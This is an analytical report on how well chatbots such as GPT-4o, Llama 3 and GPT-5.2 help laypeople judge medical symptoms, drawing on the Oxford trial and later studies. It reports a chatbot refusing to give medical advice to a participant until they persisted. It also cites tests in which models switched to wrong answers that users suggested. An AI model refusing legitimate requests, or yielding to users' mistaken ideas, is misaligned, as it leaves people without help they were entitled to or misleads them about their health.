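Current NHS advice indicates that the symptoms the participant did report already called for urgent care, which would make the omission matter less. By June 2026, the NHS's *Headaches* page told readers to call 999 or go to A&E for a headache with a very high temperature, a stiff neck or discomfort from bright lights. The participant had two of the three. The NHS's *Meningitis* page, reviewed the same month, gives the same instruction to anyone who has a stiff neck and cannot look at bright lights. Meningitis, an infection of the protective layers around the brain and spinal cord, was among the relevant conditions for this scenario.

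The conversation took place in 2024, so it would be unfair to judge it only by a page from 2026. In October 2025, the NHS's *Headaches* page had stricter criteria for emergency care. It reserved 999 and A&E for headaches that were sudden and extremely painful, or extremely painful with some further sign, such as a very high temperature together with symptoms of meningitis. Its advice for someone who felt sick, vomited and found light or noise painful was to see a GP, with no mention of urgency. A reader with the participant's symptoms could have been unsure where to go after reading that version.

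Other official advice also varies. The *Headaches* page of NHS inform, Scotland's health information service, gives a high fever with a stiff neck as its example of meningitis symptoms that need an ambulance or A&E. NICE's *Symptoms and signs in babies, children and young people* gives the red-flag combination for bacterial meningitis as fever, headache, neck stiffness and an altered level of consciousness or cognition. The "terrible headache" message mentioned only two of these four. *Meningitis*, a leaflet on the British government's website, says a very bad headache alone is not a reason to get medical help, but lists a stiff neck and a dislike of bright lights among the most important signs to look out for.

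The case is clearer for a clinician, because NICE asks clinicians to have "a high index of suspicion" for a subarachnoid hemorrhage in anyone with an unexplained, acute and severe headache. It lists neck stiffness and sensitivity to light among other symptoms. The participant didn't say when the headache had started, so a doctor couldn't have been certain that it was acute, but would have had good reason to ask. For suspected bacterial meningitis, NICE's *Rationale and impact* supports emergency transfer to hospital because delayed treatment can be fatal.

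The advice to rest was therefore unsafe even on the facts GPT-4o had. The symptoms fitted two life-threatening conditions that it didn't mention, although the participant might well have had a migraine, which can also make light painful. Doctors sometimes miss subarachnoid hemorrhages too, and NICE's committee noted that this is more likely when the patient has less specific symptoms, such as a stiff neck or sensitivity to light.

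### Newer models with incomplete headache histories

The OpenAI spokesperson also told the New York Times that current models are much better at health questions, citing internal data on hallucinations and on errors in potentially urgent situations. Independent tests from 2026 partly support this. Newer models did very well when they had all the facts, but the tests also found models reaching firm conclusions from too little information, as in the "terrible headache" conversation.

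In the closest test, Auger and Scott (2026) simulated 1,000 consultations between a doctor and a headache patient (*Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*). They divided the cases evenly among 33 diagnoses, from migraine to subarachnoid hemorrhage, and gave each patient facts that met the international criteria for the diagnosis. A language model answered a scripted doctor's questions as the patient. To imitate the variety of real patients, they varied seven traits, including talkativeness, health literacy and command of English.

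They also varied the number of clinical features in each transcript, from eight in the sparsest to 40 in a complete one. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, then read the transcripts, listed possible diagnoses and made six decisions about scans, other tests, drugs and follow-up.

With complete histories, GPT-5.2 included the correct diagnosis in its list 97.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 95.0% to 99.5%), compared with 84.9% for GPT-5-mini. Each list had about five diagnoses, so this is a more generous measure than asking for the single most likely cause. With the sparsest histories, the models still listed the correct diagnosis in every case of ordinary migraine and tension-type headache, but they found subarachnoid hemorrhage and meningitis at most half the time. That last figure is based on few cases, since an even split of 1,000 transcripts over 33 diagnoses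 and five levels of detail would leave only about six for each combination.

The contrast between common and dangerous conditions fits what happened in the Oxford trial. A model that defaults to migraine and tension headache when given few details will be right about most headaches but will miss the rare patient with a brain bleed. The "terrible headache" message reported a severe headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, which is less than even the sparsest simulated transcript contained, and GPT-4o responded with those two common diagnoses.

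GPT-5.2 listed an average of 5.28 possible diagnoses with complete histories and 5.27 with the sparsest ones. Auger and Scott had expected the models to list more when they had less information, as a careful doctor might. For scans and other tests, the models could answer that it was inappropriate to decide on the information available. GPT-5.2 chose this option 5.2% of the time with complete histories and 13.8% of the time with only a fifth of the facts. GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 3.5% to 7.2%.

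Some of the resulting advice was hazardous. With incomplete transcripts, both models advised against a lumbar puncture in every subarachnoid hemorrhage case where one was needed. The test checks fluid drawn from the lower back for traces of blood. Whether a patient needs it depends on timing, because NICE advises waiting at least 12 hours after the headache begins and does not routinely recommend the test if a scan in the first six hours was clear. When a transcript left out when the headache had started, the models should have answered that the decision couldn't be made yet, but they gave a definite yes or no. The advice given in response to the "terrible headache" message had a similar flaw, because it depended on how quickly the headache came on, which the message left out.

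The models also underestimated urgency. GPT-5-mini recommended self-management or routine follow-up in up to 54.8% of cases that threatened the patient's life or sight. The confidence interval of 40.5% to 69.0% suggests a sample of a few dozen cases. GPT-5.2 did better overall, but its odds of giving unsafe advice about urgency were 3.2 times as high for female patients as for male patients (confidence interval 1.4 to 7.1).

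These results come from fixed transcripts, so the models could not question the patient as they could in a chat. The missing facts were also random, whereas laypeople leave out particular things for particular reasons. The simulation also does not show whether the two Oxford conversations got opposite answers because of their wording or by chance. Auger and Scott varied which facts the transcripts contained, not single phrases, and their 14,000 decisions (two models, 1,000 transcripts, seven tasks) mean that each model did each task only once per transcript. The results do show that a model much newer than GPT-4o could still be overconfident when it lacked important facts.

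Other tests of recent models have found similar weaknesses. Marcus's *Please don’t trust your chatbot for medical advice* quotes a *JAMA Network Open* paper that compared 21 frontier models and found them "limited in early diagnostic reasoning", the stage when a clinician has to keep several explanations open.

A team led by Ashwin Ramaswamy tested how well ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions, recommends where to seek care. According to Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room*, clinicians wrote hypothetical cases ranging from colds to life-threatening emergencies, and the researchers compared the chatbot's recommendations with those of expert clinicians. ChatGPT Health chose the right level of care in 35.2% of non-urgent cases, 93% of routine ones, 76.9% of urgent ones and 48.4% of emergencies. In the other 51.6% of emergencies, it recommended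 slower care than the patient needed.

The figure for emergencies is alarming, but the scale partly determines which kind of mistake is possible. Emergency care is the highest level and non-urgent care the lowest, so errors in emergencies must be underestimates and errors in non-urgent cases must be overestimates. ChatGPT Health made many of both, which suggests that it tended to recommend the middle of the scale rather than consistently underestimating urgency. An appointment in the next few days would mostly waste the time of someone with a cold, but for a patient with a brain bleed it would be nearly as dangerous as resting in a dark room.

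Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients interact with AI at Mass General Brigham, suggested a reason for such errors in the New York Times article, while discussing the Oxford chatbots' trouble judging urgency even when they had the full scenario. Models learn mainly from medical textbooks and case reports, she said, and get far less practice in the open-ended decisions that doctors learn from experience. A textbook can teach a model that a thunderclap headache suggests a bleed, but it is less helpful when a patient reports a terrible headache and a stiff neck without saying how the headache started.

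## Chatbot mistakes and a kidney stone conversation that recovered

Some failures in the trial came from chatbot mistakes, not only from participants' omissions. In two of the 30 transcripts Bean and colleagues examined, the chatbot gave a correct answer, then added wrong suggestions after the participant supplied more details. In two others, the chatbot expanded on a single term in the participant's message that was not central to the case, instead of giving a broad answer. Each error appeared in about 7% of the transcripts, but the sample is so small that the true share for either could be anywhere from 2% to 21%.

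In one conversation, the chatbot also recommended calling both part of an American phone number and "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. All the participants lived in the UK, where the number is 999. The chatbot couldn't have known the country unless the participant had mentioned it, but it could have asked, or advised calling the local emergency number.

The trial's scores could not reflect this mistake, because a participant who chose "ambulance" was marked correct if the doctors had chosen it too, whatever phone number the chatbot had given. Most British adults know to dial 999, so the direct danger was probably small. Bean and colleagues worry more that even occasional errors of this kind could make users distrust a chatbot and disregard its good advice too.

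### Side details that took over the answer

The two terms that misled chatbots were "pre-eclampsia", a disorder of pregnancy marked by high blood pressure, and "Saudi Arabia", mentioned in a message about someone who had returned from there. Either detail might interest a doctor. A cough and fever after such a trip could be Middle East respiratory syndrome, a dangerous infection first identified in that country, and pre-eclampsia can begin after a birth as well as before it. The chatbots could reasonably have mentioned these possibilities among others, but they discussed little else.

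The doctors deliberately included irrelevant details in the scenarios, such as a trip abroad, which made it hard for participants to decide what to tell the chatbot. Reporting everything could distract it, but participants who reported too little might omit the location of the pain, as happened in the gallstones conversation.

Reporting too little seems to have been a bigger problem than reporting too much. The chatbots named a relevant condition far more often when they received whole scenarios, irrelevant details included, than in conversations with participants. Extra details therefore did little harm when the chatbot also had all the symptoms. A minor detail is probably most misleading in a short message, where the chatbot has little else to go on. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers' question asked for all relevant conditions, which discourages a narrow answer. Still,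 a user who can't tell which details matter is probably better off including too many.

### Experiments with distracting sentences

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, measured how much harm an irrelevant detail can do by adding one to medical exam questions. They took a term from one of the wrong answers and had GPT-4o write a sentence containing it that had no bearing on the case. Some sentences used the term as a joke or metaphor, and others applied it to someone other than the patient.

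One question described a man found on the floor outside his apartment, drowsy and slurring his speech. The added sentence mentioned that a friend of his aunt carried candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o wrongly concluded that the man himself had low blood sugar and cited the candy as evidence.

Across all the models, these sentences reduced accuracy by 1.3% to 17.9%. Proprietary models such as GPT-4o lost just under 4% on average, while general-purpose open-source models lost nearly 11%. Models that had scored higher on the original questions tended to lose less. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025) reports a similar result for 28 models on neurosurgery questions, where every model lost accuracy and the worst affected lost 20.4%.

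Vishwanath and colleagues also gave the models excerpts from a standard medical textbook, *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*. This lowered the accuracy of most models, by as much as 10.3%, and the largest improvement was 1.9%. The finding is relevant to Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies, because retrieved text can also distract a model, even when it comes from a good source.

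A harder test from October 2026 produced larger losses. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) had a language model write up to eight distracting sentences for each wrong answer, then kept the one that misled that model most. Nine open models lost between 19 and 32 percentage points. In one example, a remark about an aunt's parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers led a small Llama model to choose "teardrop cells" in a question about blood. The model's written reasoning described the parrot as a red herring but still used it as a clue.

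That example helps explain why warning a model about irrelevant details achieves so little. Vishwanath and colleagues found no significant benefit from telling models to ignore them, and Hong and colleagues found almost none. Hong and colleagues had more success with a method that blocks the model from using each sentence in turn and measures how much its current answer weakens. The method then takes the sentence with the largest effect and compares the model's internal representation of it with that of the rest of the case. If the two don't fit together, the model answers without that sentence. Three small models regained 16.7 to 22.8 points on the distracting questions this way, but they lost about two points on ordinary ones because the method sometimes blocks a real clinical finding.

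A patient's own travel or pregnancy would probably be harder for a model to filter out than a relative's parrot, because it belongs to the medical history and sometimes matters. These experiments show that one stray detail can change a model's answer, but the accuracy losses they measured are therefore a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary conversations. Neither Vishwanath and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues tested the leading chatbots of late 2026, and the pattern in the earlier results suggests that those would lose less accuracy.

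### Answers that changed as details arrived

In the two conversations where the chatbot added wrong answers to a correct one, the participants had supplied more information, as a doctor would want. The trial did not penalize wrong guesses, so the additions lowered a participant's score only if they led the participant to leave out the right answer. That could easily happen, since participants named so few conditions.

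The "curled up in pain" conversation that Amelung and colleagues published shows how a new detail can shift a chatbot's focus. The participant mentioned having thrown up twice in the past week. The chatbot restated this as "vomiting twice a week", as if it were a regular pattern, and from then on discussed the vomiting rather than the pain. When the participant asked how urgent the problem was, the chatbot replied that it had found no relevant information. When asked again, it still didn't address urgency but mentioned cyclic vomiting syndrome, a disorder that causes repeated bouts of vomiting. Amelung and colleagues also criticize the chatbot for never explaining why it had changed its assessment of how serious the symptoms were.

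In a larger experiment, though, additional information usually improved the answers. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divided 1,035 written cases into pieces and revealed them to 11 models one at a time. The models were given the question and the possible answers at the start and told to wait until they had enough information, but more than 55% of their answers came within the first two turns. On the largest set of cases, GPT-5-mini was right 76.5% of the time when it first answered and 94.8% once it had received every piece. It scored 95.5% when it received each case all at once.

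Models in this experiment changed wrong answers to right ones up to 10.6 times as often as they changed right answers to wrong ones, so the two Oxford conversations look like exceptions to a general tendency, at least for newer models. But Fang and colleagues always eventually gave the models the whole case, in clinical language. An Oxford participant could stop at any point and might never mention the decisive symptom, so a model that answers too early and corrects itself later is safe only if the user keeps talking.

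*MedKGEval* (2025) reports that models' diagnoses tended to become less accurate as conversations with simulated patients grew longer, although accuracy fell less for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 than for smaller models. Difficult cases probably take more turns to discuss, so length itself may not have caused the decline.

### How users recovered from mistakes

The kidney stone conversation is the trial's published example of a participant overcoming a chatbot's mistake. The participant used Llama 3 and played the patient with renal colic (kidney stone pain). Bean and colleagues explain in the caption that Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the participant "recovers the interaction and reaches a correct conclusion". They mention other such successes and conclude that people without medical expertise can sometimes manage a chatbot's errors.

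The participant had the advantage of a written description of the symptoms to check each reply against. They may also have already known something about kidney stones, in which case they were correcting the chatbot more than learning from it. The trial scored only the final answer, so the participant would have received the same credit either way.

Another of Amelung and colleagues' transcripts shows a conversation that recovered. The participant, playing the exhausted new mother, asked for urgent medical help, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. The participant explained that it wasn't an immediate emergency, and the chatbot told them to consult a professional. They then described constant exhaustion and breathlessness after slight exertion, and the chatbot named angina and heart attacks. In the fourth message, they added that they had almost fainted and that a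 friend thought they seemed pale and irritable and suspected postnatal depression. They also asked for "all the conditions" that could cause the symptoms. The chatbot listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, low blood sugar and anemia, which was the illness that fitted the scenario.

The chatbot gave a better answer after the fourth message, which added new symptoms and asked a broader question. Either could have prompted the improvement. The question resembles the trial's instruction to name all relevant conditions, which a patient at home would not have on the screen. The chatbot also ignored the friend's theory about depression, so a side detail does not always dominate its answer.

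Amelung and colleagues point out that, to recover the conversation, the user had to persist through the chatbot's refusals and keep any irritation in check. Many users may not be so persistent, since more than half of the real health conversations that Paruchuri and colleagues collected ended after one reply.

Bean and colleagues do not report how often participants recovered from a chatbot's mistake. To estimate that rate, someone would have to find every conversation in which the chatbot's first suggestions were wrong and count how many ended with a correct answer. The published figures do limit how high the rate could be for Llama 3, which never named a relevant condition in 33% of its conversations, or about 200 of 600. No participant in those conversations steered it to one.

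A chatbot that accepts correction may also accept a user's mistaken idea. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested this on 17 models with multiple-choice medical questions. In one test, they had a model choose between the correct answer and one wrong one. If it chose correctly, they suggested the remaining wrong answers one by one, asking each time whether it would stick or switch. In another test, they left out the correct answer, so the right choice was "none of the above". If the model chose that, they suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one.

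The table shows their results for difficult cases from *JAMA* journals. The GPT-4o version is from August 2024, when the Oxford trial began. Llama 3.1 is a slightly later version of the model in the kidney stone conversation.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 (70B) | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with all options shown at once | 69.2% | 67.2% | 78.5% |
| Chose the correct answer and kept it through every wrong suggestion | 52.5% | 37.8% | 76.2% |
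| Switched from "none of the above" to a correct suggestion | 94.4% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| Switched from "none of the above" to a wrong suggestion | 53.0% | 59.7% | 20.1% |

All three models nearly always accepted a correct suggestion, which fits what happened in the kidney stone conversation. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also accepted a wrong suggestion more than half the time. A participant convinced the pain came from indigestion might have gotten Llama 3 to agree just as easily. GPT-5.2 was much better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, though it still accepted one wrong suggestion in five.

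Guo and colleagues presented each suggestion as an answer option with no supporting symptoms or reasons. A participant correcting a chatbot can point out a symptom it missed, which gives the chatbot better grounds for changing its answer.

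## Correct suggestions that users did not adopt

Participants often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even though the chatbot had named it. Bean and colleagues found a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, each with a margin of error of about six percentage points. In all three groups, fewer than 34.5% of the final answers contained one.

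Out of every 100 cases, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in about 95 when it received the full scenario and in about 66 when it talked to participants. Participants included one in their answers in at most 34 or 35. In roughly 29 cases, then, GPT-4o could name a relevant condition from the full scenario but did not mention one in conversation, sometimes because participants had omitted symptoms. In at least 31 others, it mentioned one but participants left it out of their answers.

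| Per 100 cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Chatbot named one in conversation | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant's final answer included one | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Chatbot named one but the final answer had none | at least 31 | at least 32 | at least 38 |

These are separate measurements, not a record of the same 100 patients from start to finish. The chatbot-alone figures come from runs with no participant. The other measurements come from the same conversations, but Bean and colleagues report them as totals without linking each answer to its conversation. Some participants may have named a relevant condition from their own knowledge after the chatbot had missed it. For each participant who did, one more must have dropped a correct suggestion, so the numbers in the last row are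 minimums. Even the minimum for GPT-4o is almost half of the conversations in which it named a relevant condition.

The minimums could still be too high, because the count of mentions includes conditions that a chatbot named only to rule them out. A participant who left out such a condition was following the chatbot's advice. Bean and colleagues do not estimate how often this happened.

Of the three chatbots, Command R+ named a relevant condition most often, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions per answer. The margins of error overlap, so the rankings could be due to chance, but there is no sign that naming relevant conditions more often led users to better answers.

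### Choosing from the chatbot's suggestions

The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant (confidence interval 32.3% to 35.9%). Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their answers, of which 38.7% were relevant (36.3% to 41.4%). Participants therefore did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbots' suggestions. The confidence intervals do not overlap, which suggests that the small advantage is real.

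Poor selection mattered because participants listed fewer conditions than the chatbots suggested, an average of 1.33 per answer compared with 2.21 per conversation. The chatbots' figures imply about 0.75 relevant conditions per conversation (2.21 × 0.340), so a participant who could recognize the relevant one could usually have included it in an answer of that length. Choosing 1.33 of the 2.21 suggestions at random would have kept about 60% of the relevant ones, or 0.45 per answer. Participants' actual answers contained about 0.51 (1.33 × 0.387), and the trial's main scoring gives a slightly lower figure.

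Participants would have scored better by copying down every condition the chatbot suggested. Wrong guesses were not penalized, so they would have been marked correct whenever the chatbot named a relevant condition, about twice as often as they were. But the example given with the question, "suspected broken bone", was a single condition, so some participants may have thought that one was enough. A patient at home would also gain little from a list of every possible illness, since they would still have to decide what to do.

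Participants' answers included an average of about 1.33 conditions, counting any they thought of on their own. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* misreads this figure as the number of chatbot suggestions that users adopted. Bean and colleagues do not report how many of the conditions came from the chatbots.

### Why a correct suggestion might go unused

The researchers measured only whether a relevant condition appeared in a participant's final answer, not how the participant had understood the chatbot's reply. The Decoder writes that users misunderstood the replies, a common summary of the trial, but they may instead have overlooked the correct suggestion, disbelieved it, or been unable to tell whether it was more likely than the others.

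A suggestion is easy to overlook in a long reply. For *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed ten GPT-5 answers that corrected a patient's false assumption. In three of them, the correction made up at most 5% of the text, and the physicians found that the remaining information often "drowned out" such corrections. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), a reply to a dizzy user gives the one useful next step only at the end. Both papers rely on experts' judgments of the text and did not test what readers noticed. The Oxford chatbots named only about two conditions per conversation, so participants did not have to search a long list, but the names may have been buried in long paragraphs.

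Medical terms can be an obstacle even when the user notices them. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, interviewed 24 people in Germany who thought aloud while using ChatGPT or Ada, an app that lists possible diagnoses for the symptoms a user enters. One participant complained that ChatGPT used technical terms without knowing whom it was talking to. An Oxford participant who had never heard of a subarachnoid hemorrhage might have been reluctant to write it down.

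People also tend to doubt advice that conflicts with their expectations. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) asked 1,502 American adults to rate advice given to fictional patients. Participants found accurate advice less credible when it was counterintuitive, such as advice to treat acid reflux because a patient's chest discomfort was unlikely to be a heart attack. The effect was stronger in this case than for lower-stakes advice about diet. Participants also found advice from a nurse more credible than the same advice from an AI. An Oxford participant who had blamed a takeaway for the stomach pain might have dismissed gallstones as far-fetched.

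A chatbot's persona can also affect whether people believe its advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports that community health workers in India rejected 25.0% of correct advice from a chatbot with a friend's persona, but 9.5% from one that carried the health department's name.

A user who notices, understands and believes a suggestion still has to weigh it against the others. Marvin Kopka told Live Science that laypeople cannot tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. The Oxford figures on which suggestions users selected nearly support this. In interviews by Kopka's team, one Ada user saw that the fifth diagnosis listed applied to only 4 in 100 people and chose the most likely one. ChatGPT gave no such figures. One person was confused because ChatGPT had listed the worst diagnoses first, and others who saw several very different diagnoses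 decided to see a doctor quickly.

The published Oxford results can only partly distinguish between these explanations. Participants who could not rank the suggestions would probably select among them almost at random, but participants who overlooked some suggestions at random would produce the same figures. Widespread disbelief should produce different figures, because people who reject a chatbot's suggestions would tend to write down their own ideas.

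The trial's public dataset allows a rough check on why some participants left out a relevant condition that the chatbot had named. A researcher could look at what they wrote instead. If a participant wrote another of the chatbot's suggestions, that would indicate they trusted the chatbot enough to use its advice. If they wrote a condition the chatbot never named, they may have disbelieved the chatbot or had the idea from the start. To learn whether participants overlooked the relevant suggestion, misunderstood it or ranked it poorly, the researchers would have had to ask them straight after the conversation which suggestions they remembered, what each one meant and how likely it seemed.

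### Confidence and distrust among participants

The transcripts show signs of both too much trust in the chatbot and too little. Two participants seem to have judged it as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". These participants noticed and believed what they read, so any mistakes they made would not be due to inattention or distrust. Users can choose between suggestions by how confident the chatbot sounds, but this helps only if it sounds more confident when it is right.

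The participant who withheld facts to test the chatbot was more skeptical. This approach makes some sense, because a user has more reason to believe a suggestion that fits a symptom they haven't mentioned. But the user has to know which symptoms fit which illness, and the chatbot has less information, so its suggestions are less likely to be right. Three people are too few to show which attitude was more common, but their different attitudes make it unlikely that all the unused suggestions had a single cause.

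In the surveys, which covered many more people, participants rated their confidence in their choice of care. Bean and colleagues found that confidence tended to be higher when the choice was correct, so participants had some sense of when they were right, at least about urgency. The control group was more confident on average than the Command R+ users, but not significantly more confident than the GPT-4o or Llama 3 users. Lower confidence might help to explain why Command R+ users adopted so few of its suggestions, although participants were rating their confidence in their own decision, not in the chatbot.

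GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends or family, both for medical purposes and for general use. The other two chatbot groups did not differ significantly from the control group. GPT-4o users held this favorable view even though they had named relevant conditions less often than the control group. General distrust is therefore a poor explanation for the suggestions they left out, although they may still have doubted particular answers.

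### Advice about where to seek care

On their own, the chatbots chose the correct disposition only 56.3% of the time, so there were fewer correct suggestions for users to miss. Participants who used them scored about 12 percentage points lower, compared with a gap of about 60 points for identifying conditions. Bean and colleagues did not measure how often the chatbots recommended the correct disposition during conversations, so it is impossible to say how much of the 12-point gap arose before the chatbots gave their advice and how much after.

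For a patient, this advice may matter more than the name of an illness. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025) gives the example of someone with severe chest pain and breathlessness, who needs emergency care whether or not anyone has identified the cause. Many people also look things up with chatbots before deciding whether to see a provider. In a 2026 poll cited by *CARE-Bench*, 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, and 41% of those users gave this as a major reason.

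Besides their interviews, Kopka and colleagues ran a randomized trial that tested only how advice affects people's decisions. They showed 600 people in Germany a case written by a real patient and asked them to choose between emergency care, a doctor's visit and self-care. Participants then read an answer from either ChatGPT or Ada and chose again. The researchers had entered the case themselves, so participants could not leave out any symptoms.

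| | ChatGPT | Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice before the advice | 54.8% | 53.2% |
| Correct choice after the advice | 54.2% | 64.5% |
| Kept their original choice | 83% | 73% |
| Changed to more urgent care | 13% | 11% |
| Changed to less urgent care | 4% | 16% |

ChatGPT's advice failed to improve people's decisions even when no symptoms were missing. Most participants did not change their minds, and those who did usually chose more urgent care. When self-care was the right choice, the share who chose it fell from 16.3% to 8.1% after reading ChatGPT's answer, but rose from 13.1% to 36.9% after reading Ada's. Ada's users also mostly kept their original choice, so stubbornness alone cannot explain the difference between the two groups.

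Kopka and colleagues also report that 57% of participants who had been wrong and received correct advice from ChatGPT switched to the right answer. This figure is unreliable, because the accompanying count of 38 out of 52 is 73%, and either rate should have noticeably raised the group's overall accuracy but did not. Their trial took place in March 2024, and participants could not ask ChatGPT follow-up questions.

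### Whether people follow health advice from AI

People may be more willing to follow a chatbot's advice when they discuss their own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for the UK AI Security Institute in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those in the advice groups said they had followed its advice, including 73.0% of those who had discussed health. But 59.5% of the control group also reported following advice, so some participants may have defined this broadly.

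Users of a real symptom checker were much less willing to follow its advice. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, studied Symptomate, a free website run by their employer, Infermedica. In its chat version, a language model handles the conversation and a separate statistical program works out the advice. Of 5,104 chat users who answered a question about their plans, 34.3% intended to follow the recommended level of care. This share was 85.4% among those advised to look after themselves, 23.7% among those sent to an emergency room and 11.5% among those told to call an ambulance.

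Only 54% of people who started a chat completed it, and fewer than a third of those who did answered that question, so the exact percentages may not apply to users in general. The contrast between self-care and ambulance advice is still too large to dismiss. If Oxford participants were similarly reluctant, that might help explain why they underestimated urgency, though choosing "ambulance" on a form is a much smaller step than calling one.

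Both studies relied on what people said they had done or would do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026), a review of earlier research, identified the same weakness in experiments on symptom assessment. Those experiments had found that people were less inclined to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's.

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied over 10,000 outpatient visits to a Chinese hospital, randomly offering some patients a chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, but the offer still reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test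 by 2.7 points, from 23%.

A chatbot's advice can therefore influence real medical decisions. But these patients received fairly consistent advice to be careful with medicines and get tested, and they made the final decision with a doctor. The Oxford participants had to choose between competing diagnoses alone.

Greater trust would not necessarily have helped these users. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) found that laypeople rated inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a later experiment, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with the help of an AI that explained its reasoning. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI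 was wrong. People who saw the AI's answer before forming their own opinion deferred to it more.

Doctors can also trust language models too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model. When their own answer had been wrong and the model's was right, they adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time. Supporting citations raised this rate from 34% to 77%, but they also lowered the rate at which physicians resisted wrong advice from 92% to 35%.

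About two thirds of the conditions that the Oxford chatbots suggested were not on the doctors' lists, and a more persuasive chatbot would have led participants to adopt more of those as well. Participants needed a way to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The frequencies that Ada displays are one possibility, but Kopka and colleagues did not test whether the numbers themselves improved anyone's decision.

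## Why simulated patients did not reveal the same failures

Developers often test medical chatbots on simulated patients, which are quicker to arrange than volunteers. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants to find out whether such a test would have predicted the participants' difficulties. The simulated patients did better than people had, and their scores poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

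### The experiment with GPT-4o as the patient

GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of chatbot and scenario. The researchers adapted its instructions from an earlier medical simulation. They told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and to assess its symptoms from the written case with an AI model's help. It had to put medical terms into lay language, keep its messages reasonably short, stay in character and invent no symptoms. GPT-4o opened each conversation and exchanged messages with the chatbot before answering the same two questions as the participants. Because one model played every patient, differences between patients could not explain differences between the chatbots' results.

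| | Named a relevant condition | Correct disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a chatbot | 60.7% (± 5.5) | 57.3% (± 5.6) |
| Participant using a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced part of the drop in naming relevant conditions. Simulated patients named them about 34 percentage points less often than the chatbots did alone, compared with a drop of about 60 points for participants. On disposition, simulated patients did no worse than the chatbots alone, so the simulation did not reproduce that failure at all.

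The simulation would also have led to the wrong answer to the trial's main question. The control group named a relevant condition at most about 48% of the time, well below the simulated patients' 60.7%. A developer who had run only the simulation would have expected chatbots to help people more than a web search does, but the people using chatbots did worse than the control group.

The simulated patients' results were also much more uniform than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten runs ended in the correct disposition or none did. If every run had an independent 57.3% chance of success, all ten would have the same result only about once in 250 times. Differences in difficulty between scenarios explain part of this uniformity, but human participants' results varied more with the same scenarios and chatbots. Running a combination ten times therefore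 revealed little more than running it once.

### What the regression slopes mean

A simulation that overestimates participants' scores could still be useful if it showed which scenarios they find hardest. To check this, the researchers fitted a straight line for each chatbot, relating the participants' average score on each scenario to the simulated patients' average. The slope is the expected change in the participants' score for each additional point in the simulated patients' score.

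| Slope (± margin of error) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Relevant conditions | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

GPT-4o's slope of 0.33 means that if simulated patients chose the right disposition 10 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, participants did so only about 3 points more often. If the simulation had overestimated participants' success by the same amount in every scenario, the slope would have been 1. All six slopes are below 1 by more than their margin of error, and only GPT-4o's slope for disposition is clearly above zero.

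The slopes for disposition make the simulation look slightly worse than it was. Nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, so two scenarios typically differed by either 100 points or none. When the simulated scores differ by 100 points, a slope of 0.33 predicts a 33-point difference between participants' scores, which would be a useful warning if the slope held up with more than ten scenarios.

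Simulated patients' performance did not predict how well participants identified conditions in each scenario. With Llama 3, participants tended to do slightly worse on the scenarios where simulated patients did better, though the margin of error for this relationship includes zero. A developer could not have used the simulation to find the scenarios where people would fail to name a plausible illness.

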